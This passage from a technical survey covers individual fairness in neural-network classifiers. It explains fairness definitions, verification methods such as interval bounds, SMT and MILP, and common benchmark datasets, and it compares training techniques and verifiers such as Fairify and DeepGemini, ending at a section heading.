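# Certifying individual fairness after training and guaranteeing it during training in neural networks

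## Individual fairness and the two points at which it can be guaranteed

Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the respects that matter for a decision receive the same outcome, or nearly the same. In computer science, the requirement applies to classifiers, programs that sort each person's record into a class such as "good credit risk" or "bad credit risk". Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers from a large number of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the answers fit past cases. Nobody writes down the resulting decision rule, so nobody can check by reading it whether it treats similar people alike. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs, which can either come after training, when the weights are final, or concern the training itself.

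Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan applicant, but approves the loan when a clerk changes only the entry for sex in her record from female to male. Sex is a protected attribute, an input that should not decide the outcome. Race and age are other common ones. The two records form a counterexample to the network's fairness. The bank could look for more counterexamples by flipping the entry for every past applicant, but even if it found none, the next applicant might have a new combination of age, income and debts. A proof of fairness has to cover those new combinations too.

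### Definitions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put the requirement into mathematics. They start from a metric d, a function that gives the distance between any two people x and y with respect to one task, such as repaying a loan. A classifier M assigns each person a probability for each outcome. It is fair if, for every pair x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

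where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities lie. With two outcomes and the usual choice of D (the total variation distance), the left side is the difference between the two approval probabilities. Two applicants at distance 0.05 may then have approval chances of 70% and 74%, but not of 70% and 80%. Mathematicians call a bound of this kind a Lipschitz condition: the output cannot change faster than the input.

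The definition does not specify the metric. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil-rights organisation to propose it, and they considered its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. The definition also does not require the classifier to be accurate. A bank that approves every applicant with probability one half satisfies the condition under any metric. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a constraint and look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that meet it. A neural network that gives everyone the same answer is also perfectly fair under this definition, so a useful fair network has to be more accurate than that one.

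Work on neural networks mostly uses narrower conditions that a program can check. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, split a record into the protected attributes s and everything else, x, and require

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for all x, s₁ and s₂.

Attribute-flip fairness requires that two people who are identical except in the protected attribute s always get the same label. A network that never receives s satisfies it automatically. A network that ignores the entry for race but infers race from the zip code also satisfies it, because flipping the race entry doesn't change the zip code. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy et al., 2021) gives zip code as an example of a proxy for race.

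Distance-based fairness lets the two people differ a little in other respects too. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, state it with two tolerances:

if d(x′, x″) ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ.

Here f gives a score, such as a probability of repayment, ε is the distance within which two people count as similar, and δ is the largest gap allowed between their scores. A simple metric adds up the weighted differences between two people's attributes and gives protected attributes zero weight, so two people who differ only in sex are at distance zero. The designer can also lower the weights of attributes that correlate with sex, so that the condition can cover proxies that an attribute flip misses. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, define similarity by a logical rule instead.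 One such rule counts two people as similar if all their categories except race match and each numerical entry differs by no more than a set margin. Their margin for age is about four years in a dataset of US incomes.

Two people whose scores differ by no more than δ can still get different labels. If δ is 0.05 and the bank approves every score above 0.5, a man with a score of 0.51 and a woman with 0.49 satisfy the condition, but only the man is approved. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) instead requires similar people to get the same label, where two people might count as similar if their ages differ by up to five years. This requirement is very strict when it applies to all possible inputs. A man of 20 must get the same label as a woman of 25, who must get the same label as a man of 30, and so on, so age cannot affect the decision at all.

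Group fairness, the more widely adopted family of definitions, compares statistics across groups. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) gives three measures to which most others are equivalent. Independence requires that groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, separation requires that they have the same error rates, and sufficiency requires that positive decisions are correct equally often in each group. A firm can satisfy independence and still treat individuals badly. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that picks unqualified members of a minority at the required rate so that it can justify turning the minority away later. Proving individual fairness also does not guarantee equal approval rates. If the metric places most members of one group far from most members of another, a classifier can meet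 the Lipschitz condition and approve the two groups at very different rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when no distance exceeds 1, the largest possible difference equals the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to be moved to match the other.

### Whom a guarantee covers

A local guarantee bounds how much the outcome can vary among all records similar to a given person's. A developer can compute it for everyone in a test set and report the percentage for whom it holds, but each new applicant requires a new computation. A global guarantee covers every possible input, so it implies the local guarantee for each person. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, call global certification the gold standard but object that it constrains extreme outliers, such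 as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small-business loan.

They propose a distributional guarantee as a middle course. It starts from the people in the data, P⁰, and considers every population P\* within a distance γ of them, where the distance (the Wasserstein distance) again measures how far one would have to move people to turn one population into the other. The guarantee bounds the average unfairness in the worst of these populations:

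max over P\* of E[I(f, x)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over people x from P\*, and I(f, x) is the largest difference in score between x and anyone similar to x. (Wicker and colleagues swap the two letters, with δ for the distance between people and ε for the gap in scores.) Since the bound is on an average, it promises nothing to a particular person. An average of 0.02 is compatible with a population in which 49 people out of 50 face no gap and the fiftieth faces a gap of 1, the largest possible between two probabilities.

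### What a verifier computes

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a fairness condition and tries to prove or refute the condition. It is sound if it never calls an unfair network fair. Zhang and Sun distinguish three verdicts: fair, unfair and undecided. A verdict is often undecided because time ran out. A sound verifier may still fail to prove that a fair network is fair, and return undecided. Some verifiers cut the input domain into boxes and check each one separately. They must prove every box to prove the whole network fair, and a counterexample in any box refutes it. The certified share is the percentage of the domain for which the verifier has found a proof.

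Most of the verifiers work on ReLU networks. Each hidden unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Interval bound propagation replaces each input with a range and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. To get the lower end of a sum, it uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. It does the opposite for the upper end. The method is sound because the resulting ranges contain every output the network can produce from those inputs.

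The ranges may also contain outputs that the network cannot produce. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, show this on a network with two inputs and two hidden units. The protected input x₁ ranges over [0, 8] and the other input x₂ over [−1, 1]:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂.

The label is positive if y is at least zero. The sums inside h₁ and h₂ both range from 0 − 6 = −6 to 8 + 6 = 14, and ReLU cuts both ranges to [0, 14]. Interval arithmetic therefore places the output between 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 and 1. The output cannot reach −1.8, because both units would have to equal 14 at once, and h₁ reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1, while h₂ reaches it only when x₂ is −1. When both units are active, the x₂ terms cancel and h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 16. When one of them is off, the total is at most 12. The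 true minimum is therefore 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation because it treats the two units as independent.

This network is in fact unfair, because changing x₁ from 4 to 8 at x₂ = 0 moves the output from 0.2 to −0.6. Raising the constant in the last formula from 1 to 1.7 makes the network fair, since the true outputs then run from 0.1 to 1.7 and everybody gets the positive label. Interval arithmetic, however, gives a range of −1.1 to 1.7, which includes both labels, so the result is "undecided". Splitting the range of x₂ at zero and treating the halves separately raises the lower end to −0.5, which is still negative and so doesn't prove that the network is fair.

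Solvers can avoid this slack, but they take longer. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Biswas and Rajan give it two copies of the same network and require the two inputs to differ only in the protected attribute and the outputs to have opposite signs. Any values that satisfy these constraints are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the network is fair, and if it runs out of time, the result is unknown. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so n units can split the problem into 2ⁿ cases.

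Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a network, these variables can record which units are on. Benussi and colleagues use MILP to search for the largest difference in score between any two people within distance ε of each other. If that maximum is at most δ, the network is fair in the distance-based sense. Their encoding is exact for ReLU units. For other kinds of unit, and for some metrics, it overestimates the maximum, so any proof of fairness is still valid, but the method may fail to prove that a fair network is fair. A run that stops early still gives a valid upper bound on the maximum.

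### The benchmark tables

Much of the evidence comes from six public tabular datasets. The sizes and class shares below come from Le Quy and colleagues, except those for Health, which come from Ruoss and colleagues. The protected attributes are the ones Zhang and Sun use. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the more common class.

| Table | Records | Prediction task | Protected attribute | Constant answer |
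|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 (US, 1994) | Race, sex | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk (1973–1975) | Age, sex | 70% |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Client takes a term deposit (Portugal, 2008–2013) | Age | 88% |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Recidivism within two years (Florida, 2013–2014) | Race | 55% |
| Health | 218,415 | Ten-year mortality of patients | Sex | 68% |
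| Law School | 20,798 | Passing the bar exam (US, 1991) | Sex | 89% |

Papers use different versions of the same datasets. Biswas and Rajan, like Zhang and Sun, work with 32,561 Adult records, and many experiments on COMPAS use the 6,172 records that remain after cleaning. More than one dataset is called "Law School". In the version Le Quy and colleagues describe, about eight students pass the bar for every one who fails. Ruoss and colleagues also describe their task as predicting bar passage, yet only 26% of the labels in their test set are positive, so always predicting the negative class is 73.7% accurate. An accuracy of 85% would therefore be good on their data but poor on Le Quy and colleagues' version. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) uses over 100,000 applications from 2005 to 2007 and predicts admission.

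Some of the columns do not record what their names suggest. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that an applicant's sex cannot be recovered from German Credit, because one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. A valid proof that a network ignores the "sex" column in this table therefore does not show that it ignores sex. The COMPAS labels record re-arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. This affects what an accuracy figure means, but not a proof of attribute-flip fairness, because the definition does not use the true label. Ruoss and colleagues derive the Health label by splitting the Charlson Index, a score of a patient's illnesses, at its median, so the label does not record deaths.

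### Weights or procedure

A proof of individual fairness can be about a network's finished weights or about the procedure that produced them. In post-hoc certification, a verifier examines one network after training. The proof holds however the network was trained, but it no longer applies once someone retrains the network. A training-time guarantee is a theorem about a training procedure or an architecture. If its assumptions hold, every network that the procedure yields is fair and nobody needs to inspect the weights, but this also means that no check on the weights is in place if a step in the theorem fails. Certified training combines elements of both approaches by minimising a provable bound on unfairness together with the prediction error. A low bound during training does not by itself show that the final network would pass certification.

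## Deleting the protected attribute, averaging over it, and penalising its effect

A network that never receives the protected attribute s satisfies attribute-flip fairness automatically, so a developer who deletes s needs no verifier. The network computes a function g(x; w) of the rest of the record, x, and the weights, w, so

f(x, s₁) = g(x; w) = f(x, s₂)

for all x, s₁ and s₂. The argument uses no property of w. The equation therefore holds before training, after every update of the weights and after any later retraining. It also holds for networks of any size, including those too large for an SMT solver. The guarantee is global, and an auditor can confirm it by reading the list of input columns.

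Even without the "sex" column, a network trained on the Adult dataset still receives the sex of many people, because the dataset also records whether a married person is a husband or a wife. A developer can easily spot and remove a column of this kind, but a proxy such as zip code is harder to deal with because it may also help to predict loan repayment.

### A proxy calculation

Suppose a bank trains a model on past outcomes of the form y = q + s, where q measures an applicant's finances and s is a protected attribute that takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. Each record also contains z, such as a district code, which equals s for 90% of the people in each group. Finances are unrelated to s and z, and z has no effect of its own on the outcome.

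If the bank deletes s, the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is q plus the average value of s among people with the same z. That average is 0.9 when z = 1 and 0.1 when z = 0, so the score is

q + 0.1 + 0.8z.

Training has given z a weight of 0.8, although z does not affect the outcome. The average of z is 0.9 in the group with s = 1 and 0.1 in the group with s = 0. With equal finances, the two groups' average scores therefore differ by 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.64. The gap would be 1 if the bank used s openly, so deleting s removes only about a third of it. If the bank approves scores above 1.5, then among applicants with q = 1 it approves 90% of those with s = 1 and 10% of those with s = 0.

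Now suppose that the bank trains on q, z and s together. The best model is q + s, with no weight on z, because z predicts nothing once s is known. For each applicant, the bank computes the score once with s = 0 and once with s = 1, and takes the mean:

½(q + 0) + ½(q + 1) = q + 0.5.

Applicants with equal finances now get equal scores, whatever their group. This rule and the rule obtained by deleting s both pass the flip test, since neither uses the applicant's own value of s.

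Averaging gives the least accurate predictions here, with a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.09 after deletion and zero for the full model. Deletion does better because z reveals most of s. Whether the bank should want that extra accuracy depends on why s affected the outcomes in its records. If earlier loan officers gave one group better terms, and that group repaid more reliably as a result, the extra accuracy comes from reproducing the officers' decisions.

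### Averaging over the attribute

Economists and actuaries developed averaging for statistical models that set prices or decide eligibility. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, wanted to remove proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning the proxies themselves. They illustrated their method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to select unemployed people for job-search help. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, arrived at essentially the same procedure and gave it a probabilistic justification. Their price for a person with record x is

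h(x) = Σₛ p(s) f(x, s),

where f(x, s) is the full model's prediction and p(s) is the share of group s in the population. The best price after deletion has a similar form:

Σₛ p(s | x) f(x, s),

where p(s | x) is the share of group s among people with the record x. Only the weights differ. After deletion, the price moves towards the full model's price for whichever group the record suggests. Averaging gives everyone the same weights.

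The averaged price does not depend on the person's own s, so it satisfies attribute-flip fairness for every input and any f, even a badly trained one. A developer can therefore apply averaging to a finished network without changing its weights, but must evaluate the network once for each value of s. For a classifier, the developer averages the probabilities first and then compares the result with the cutoff.

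Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented health insurer. Women make up 45% of its customers but 85% of its smokers and 30% of its non-smokers. The table gives claims per customer.

| | Women | Men | After deletion | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Smokers pay more after deletion than after averaging, because a smoker in this example is probably a woman and women claim more often. Women cause 53.6% of the claims but pay 47.8% of the total after deletion and 45.7% after averaging. The direction would reverse if women smoked less than men but still claimed more often. Deletion would then understate the effect of smoking, and smokers would pay more after averaging.

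Averaging can also make total premiums differ from total claims. In the example, the averaged prices bring in 110.77 units against 112 units of claims. The insurer can correct this by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their population share of 44.8%. Flip fairness still holds because the new weights are the same for everyone. Whatever the weights, the averaged price lies between the full model's lowest and highest price for the same record. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) compares the averaged price with a newer premium that can fall outside this range. In that paper's example, men are the costlier group, and the riskiest customers pay more under the newer premium than the full model would charge even men.

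The two rules agree when s is statistically independent of x, because p(s | x) then equals p(s). *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that they also agree when the outcome does not depend on s once x is known. The full model then gives the same prediction for every s, so the weights make no difference.

Flipping the protected attribute cannot distinguish averaging from deletion, but a stricter definition in *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) can. It compares two insurers that have the same mix of records, the same mix of groups and the same expected claims for each combination of x and s, and differ only in how x and s are associated. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it gives a person the same price at both. Suppose a competitor of the health insurer has as many women and as many smokers, but no link between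 sex and smoking. Deletion would charge a smoker 0.229 at the original insurer and 0.200 at the competitor, whereas averaging would charge 0.200 at both. The paper treats this requirement as a form of individual fairness and shows that it does not imply any of the three common group criteria. For example, if women smoke more, they still pay more on average. The paper also shows that equal average prices across groups do not imply the requirement.

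Unlike deletion, averaging requires the developer to have s for the training records, though not for new customers. An insurer may have neither this data nor the legal right to collect it. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, reduce the requirement with a network that takes only x as input and has a separate output for each value of s. Averaging those outputs gives the price. An extended version also predicts s for customers whose entry is missing, so it can learn from their records too. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every entry was present, and when many entries were missing it was much more accurate than a network trained only on the complete records.

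The full model must also predict outcomes for combinations of inputs that may never occur. If one value of the education column is "girls' college", the data contain no men with that value, so the model's prediction for such a man is a guess. Lindholm and colleagues suggest dropping the column or extrapolating under an untestable assumption. Strong proxies cause a milder form of the problem. In the bank's data, z differs from s for only one person in ten, so a network trained on few records may learn part of the effect of s through z. Averaging over s would then leave that part in the score.

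### Training on swapped and altered records

Deleting the protected attribute or averaging over it does not limit how much the score changes when two people also differ slightly in age or income. Proofs of distance-based fairness cover that case. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed training methods that reduce violations of distance-based fairness but do not prove that none remain.

A simple method copies every training record, changes s in the copy and keeps the label. In the enlarged dataset, each x occurs equally often with each value of s and with the same labels, so s no longer helps to predict the label. The best prediction is then the average outcome for x, which is the same rule that deletion gives. In the bank example, that rule still gives z a weight of 0.8. A network trained on finite data will only approximate the rule and may keep some dependence on s, so this method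 is a poor substitute for deletion if s has its own column.

Text has no column for the protected attribute that could be deleted. Counterfactual logit pairing (2018) instead replaces a word for one identity, such as "gay", with another, such as "straight", and penalises the change in the network's output. Yurochkin and Sun (2020) tested it on a classifier of toxic comments in *SenSeI*. The share of comments that kept the same classification across all of 50 identity words rose from 62.1% with ordinary training to 76.3%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell from 80.7% to 79.5%.

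SenSR, short for sensitive subspace robustness, searches for the most damaging change to a record instead of choosing a swap at random. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, start from a set of sensitive directions, which are changes to a record that should not matter. For Adult, they used the sex column, the race column and the weighted combination of the other columns that best predicts sex. Movement along these directions counts as zero distance. The method then solves

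minimise over w the maximum of E[loss] over all populations P\* with W(P\*, P⁰) ≤ ε.

Here P⁰ is the training data, W is the Wasserstein distance based on this metric, and loss is the prediction error. In each round, the program takes a batch of records and alters each one by gradient steps that increase the error minus λ times the squared distance moved, so movement along the sensitive directions is not penalised. It raises λ if the records have moved further on average than allowed and lowers it if they have moved less. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered records.

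SenSeI, short for sensitive set invariance, compares the network's two outputs directly. It minimises

E[loss] + ρR,

where R is the largest average difference in output that one can produce by moving people an average distance of at most ε. The search for altered records works much as in SenSR, but it looks for a large change in output instead of a large error. This separates fairness from accuracy. The developer sets the balance between them through ρ. SenSR instead requires the outputs for altered records to match the training label, so a network can only do well if it is also accurate.

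### Results on Adult

The two papers report results on Adult for networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. The sex and race column comes from a test that makes four copies of each record, one for each combination of two sexes and two race categories, and checks whether all four get the same label. A similar test changes "husband" to "wife". The last column gives the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies members of a class. The figures are averages over ten random splits of the data.

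| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Same label for all sexes and races | Same label for husband and wife | Gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% | 0.179 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 0.068 |
| SenSeI (ρ = 40) | 76.8% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.043 |

Projection is a stronger form of deletion. Before training, Yurochkin and colleagues removed the sex and race columns from the data, along with the combination of other columns that best predicts sex. The 100% in the table follows from this construction and would hold for any test set. The loss of 0.2 points of balanced accuracy could be chance, since the standard errors may be as large as one point. On this dataset, projection therefore achieved attribute-flip fairness for sex and race with almost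 no loss of accuracy. However, changing "husband" to "wife" still altered the label of 13% of the people, and most of the gap between the sexes remained.

SenSR and SenSeI reduced those effects much further but lowered balanced accuracy by four and six points, respectively. SenSR did so for the husband and wife categories even though its sensitive directions did not use them directly. Neither method matched projection on the test for which projection has a proof. With SenSR, 1.6% of the records still got different labels when only sex or race changed, or roughly 140 people in a test set of 9,000. A developer could remove the columns first and then train with SenSR or SenSeI to limit the influence of proxies.

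The choice of sensitive directions matters as much as the search. Yurochkin and colleagues also trained a classifier to rate words as positive or negative, then applied it to people's names. Ordinary training left a gap of 7.01 between typically white and typically African-American names. SenSR reduced it to 0.30 with directions learned from a general list of baby names, while accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. Using the test names themselves as directions reduced the gap to 0.11, but fitting the directions so closely to one set of names made the classifier less fair outside it. The gap between a sentence about Italian food and the same sentence about Mexican food was 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the general list.

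Both papers describe their networks as provably or certifiably fair, in a statistical sense. Yurochkin and Sun prove that R on the training data is close to R in the whole population, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n for n records. They also prove that if R is at most δ, then the share of people whose score can change by τ or more within distance ε is at most δ/τ. With R = 0.02, at most 10% of people face a gap of 0.2 or more. The theorem does not identify those people or rule out that they exist. It also requires the true maximum, but a gradient search on a neural network may stop at a smaller value and make the network look fairer than it is. Interval bounds can exceed the true maximum and make the network look less fair than it is.

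### Adversarial debiasing under a verifier

In the Adult results, adversarial debiasing narrowed the gap between men and women but made the labels more sensitive to sex and race. The method trains a classifier together with an adversary, a separate network that is trained to predict s from the classifier's output. The classifier is trained to predict the outcome accurately while making s hard for the adversary to predict.

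In *FairNNV*, Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined the method with a verifier. They trained three networks on Adult and debiased each with sex as the protected attribute. All three group fairness measures improved in every network, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. They then took 100 people from the data. For each person, the verifier computed the exact set of outputs for all records that differ in sex and by up to ε in the numerical entries, with ε between 0.02 and 0.1. The verified fairness score is the percentage of people for whom every such record provably gets the same label. The debiased networks generally scored lower than the originals.

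Tumlin and colleagues suggest that debiasing may work on the observed data but fail on nearby records that the data do not cover. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Suppose the average of q is 0.5 higher in the group with s = 1. A network that receives s can equalise the group averages by subtracting 0.5 from every score in that group. The adversary then learns less from the scores, but flipping s changes a person's score by 0.5. Lindholm and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that equalise average prices by transforming the data, because the adjustments depend explicitly on the protected attribute. The fall from 86.5% to 84.1% in the Adult table fits this explanation, since that test changes only sex and race and uses no unusual records.

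The verified fairness score needs some caution because a person counts as fair only if the verifier finishes. A run that reaches the 600-second limit therefore lowers the score without any counterexample. It is also unclear which label the tool uses for comparison. *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the documentation from VeriVITAL, the laboratory behind the tool, describes a comparison with the network's original prediction, but the example code in the tutorial of the same name compares the outputs with the true label. Under the tutorial's check, anyone the network misclassifies counts as unfair, even if sex makes no difference to the result.

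The published scores are consistent with the tutorial's version. When only the protected attribute changed, the three German Credit networks scored 74% to 77%, with accuracies of 74% to 76%. The Bank Marketing networks scored 84% to 89%, with accuracies of about 89%. If the experiments did use the true label, the scores understate the fairness of all the networks, both original and debiased. But changes in accuracy of less than 0.3 points could hardly explain a marked drop after debiasing. The direction of the Adult result is therefore probably right, but the scores do not measure how many people face unequal treatment.

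### Learning the distance from judgments

SenSR and SenSeI both need a distance that specifies who counts as similar, and the sensitive directions for Adult came from the researchers' own choices. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead learn the distance from people's answers to questions of the form "is person i more similar to person j or to person k?" Experts usually find such questions easier than putting a number on how similar two people are. An earlier algorithm by Christina Ilvento also used such questions, but it needed error-free answers and a few numerical distances.

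The distance they learn is a Mahalanobis distance,

d(xᵢ, xⱼ)² = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ K (xᵢ − xⱼ),

where the matrix K gives a weight to each entry of the record and to each pair of entries. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, describes how often an expert errs. The probability that the expert judges i to be closer to k than to j is

exp(d(xᵢ, xⱼ)²) / [exp(d(xᵢ, xⱼ)²) + exp(d(xᵢ, xₖ)²)].

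If the squared distances are 2 to j and 1 to k, the expert picks k, the closer person, 73% of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert picks each person half the time.

The algorithm finds the K that makes the observed answers most likely. It writes K as AAᵀ, where A has few columns, and improves A by gradient descent. Gradient descent might converge slowly or to the wrong answer from a bad starting point, so the algorithm first computes a rough estimate of A. It treats the comparisons as a random walk over pairs of people that visits distant pairs more often. The long-run visit frequencies give approximate distances, and an eigenvector calculation turns these into the estimate. Olson and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the data distribution, the error in K after T steps with n people is at most a constant times e⁻ᵀ + 1/n.

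To test the method, they drew a random matrix K for each dataset, simulated the experts' answers from it and tried to recover it. They then trained networks with SenSeI on the estimated distance. They measured fairness as the ratio of the network's error on an unfavourably altered record to its error on the original, which should be close to 1 for a fair network. On two synthetic and three real datasets, the ratios under the estimated and true distances differed by at most 0.6%. For a dataset on credit card defaults, they were 0.998 and 1.003. A network with constant output would have a ratio of 1 under any distance, so this agreement is informative only if the network also predicts well.

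The simulation shows that the algorithm can recover a distance of this form when the answers follow the model, but it provides no evidence about whether real judgments follow it. The synthetic datasets have 120 people, which gives 120 × 119 × 118 ≈ 1.69 million possible triplets. The experiments used about half of them, and no panel of loan officers could answer 840,000 questions. Real experts may also consider a man and a woman with the same finances less alike than two men with the same finances. The learned K would then give weight to sex, and a network trained on it could treat the man and the woman differently without violating the condition. Deleting the sex column as well would stop sex from affecting the output directly, but it could still have an effect through proxies.

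## Proofs over the whole input domain of a trained network

Networks trained with SenSR, SenSeI or adversarial debiasing can still change some people's labels when only their recorded sex or race changes. If the network still takes the protected attribute as an input, a developer or auditor has to examine the finished weights to find out whether it satisfies attribute-flip fairness. A global proof has to cover the whole input domain, which is a box defined by a lowest and a highest value for each attribute. The box contains every combination of values within these ranges, which researchers usually take from the training data.

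### Comparing two copies of the network

Flipping the protected attribute in every possible record would show whether a network is fair without any proof, but there are usually far too many records to check. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) report in *FairQuant* that German Credit has more than 435 trillion possible records, although the dataset contains only 1,000.

Researchers already had verifiers for robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input do not change its label. A robustness verifier takes one input x and tries to prove that every input within a distance δ of x gets the same label. To cover the whole domain, δ would have to be large enough to include every input, and the verifier would have to prove that the network gives them all the same label. That is false for any bank's network that approves some applicants and rejects others, even if it ignores sex.

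Fairness instead compares two runs of the network, which makes it what computer scientists call a 2-safety property. Verifiers can handle such properties by joining two copies of the network into a larger one, a technique known as self-composition. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, write out the construction. The joint network takes the input (p, n, p′), where n holds the unprotected attributes and p and p′ are two values of the protected one. If the original first layer multiplies p by a matrix W₁ and n by a matrix W₂ and adds b, the joint first layer computes

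W₁p + W₂n + b and W₁p′ + W₂n + b.

From there, each copy continues separately with the original weights. A final step outputs 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree.

Any input for which the joint network outputs 1 is a counterexample to the fairness of the original network, and every counterexample gives such an input. The original network is therefore fair exactly when the joint network always outputs 0. Ordinary verifiers can check this condition because it concerns one input at a time. However, the joint network has twice as many ReLU units as the original, which can square the number of cases a solver must consider.

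Kim and colleagues gave joint networks to α,β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier. It found counterexamples within seconds but stopped at the first one. A single pair disproves fairness, but the bank can't tell from it whether unequal treatment is rare or widespread.

### Fairify

Fairify, the verifier by Biswas and Rajan, also compares two copies of the network but first divides the problem into smaller ones. It uses an SMT solver to search for two records within the domain that differ only in the protected attribute and whose outputs have opposite signs. The query leaves out the final sigmoid function that many classifiers use to turn the output into a probability, because the probability exceeds one half exactly when the output is positive. The query needs the trained network's weights and the bounds of the domain, but no correct labels.

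Fairify then cuts the domain into smaller boxes by dividing every attribute with a wide range into shorter intervals. In the experiments, this gave 510 boxes for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult. Fairify checks them in random order, so even a run that ends early will have checked boxes from different parts of the domain.

Within a small box, many ReLU units output zero for every input, so deleting them changes no result. To find them, Fairify first uses interval arithmetic to compute the largest value each unit's weighted sum can reach. If that value is zero or less, the unit is always off. Fairify then runs short solver queries to find more such units among those that remain. Depending on the network, these two steps removed between 11% and 96% of the units on average.

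The solver then has 100 seconds to answer the query for the pruned network. If the solver fails, Fairify also removes units that stayed off in 1,000 simulated records and seem unlikely to switch on, then tries for another 100 seconds. This second pruning can change the network's answers, so any resulting proof applies only to the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead of the original, and they measured no loss of accuracy.

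Pruning made the method workable. Without it, the solver ran for up to 30 hours on each of 25 networks and reached an answer for only one. Dividing the input domain into boxes without pruning did not help.

In one box of the input domain for AC-3, a network trained on the Adult dataset, Fairify pruned 86% of the units and found a counterexample in 21 seconds. The counterexample is a pair of people who are both 89 years old, work 59 hours a week and differ in only one entry. Biswas and Rajan describe that entry as race, but its position in the published records corresponds to sex in the dataset's usual column order.

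The 25 networks have between 9 and 300 hidden units. Biswas and Rajan took 16 of them from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code, and the rest from earlier research. The protected attribute was age for Bank Marketing, sex for German Credit and race for Adult. Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify found counterexamples in 19 networks and left 6 undecided. With doubled time limits and smaller boxes, it found counterexamples in three of those six.

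Fairify did not prove any network fair over the whole domain. It came closest with GC-4, a German Credit network with ten hidden units, where it proved 199 of the 201 boxes fair and found counterexamples in the other two. For AC-4, an Adult network with 200 units, it attempted only 8 of the 16,000 boxes in half an hour and decided none of them.

### Libra and DeepGemini

Since almost every network fails the full test, several researchers have measured how much of the domain passes. Libra, a verifier that Caterina Urban and colleagues published in 2020, works backwards from the labels to regions of the input domain. It then checks whether regions with different labels overlap once the protected attribute is ignored. The regions are approximate and may be too large, so Libra can prove fairness but cannot produce a counterexample. It is also slow, taking several hours on a network with 20 hidden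 units, according to Kim and colleagues.

*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two-copy construction with Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks. If the solver finds a counterexample in a box or runs out of time, DeepGemini cuts the box in half and tries both halves. Its "fairness score" is the share of the domain that it has proved fair, which can only grow as the program runs. On COMPAS networks with 50 to 250 hidden units, the average score after 30 minutes was 51%, compared with 27% for Libra. Xie and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which attribute to cut, and none was consistently better than choosing at random.

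They also asked narrower questions, such as whether race affects the label of any woman under 25. For each of six combinations of dataset and network size, they trained ten networks on data with a built-in bias and ten on data without it. DeepGemini found counterexamples in 54 of the 60 networks trained on biased data and in 17 of the 60 trained on unbiased data. It proved the rest fair for the people in question. Complete proofs are therefore possible for small networks and limited groups of people, but unbiased training data did not guarantee a fair network.

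### FairQuant

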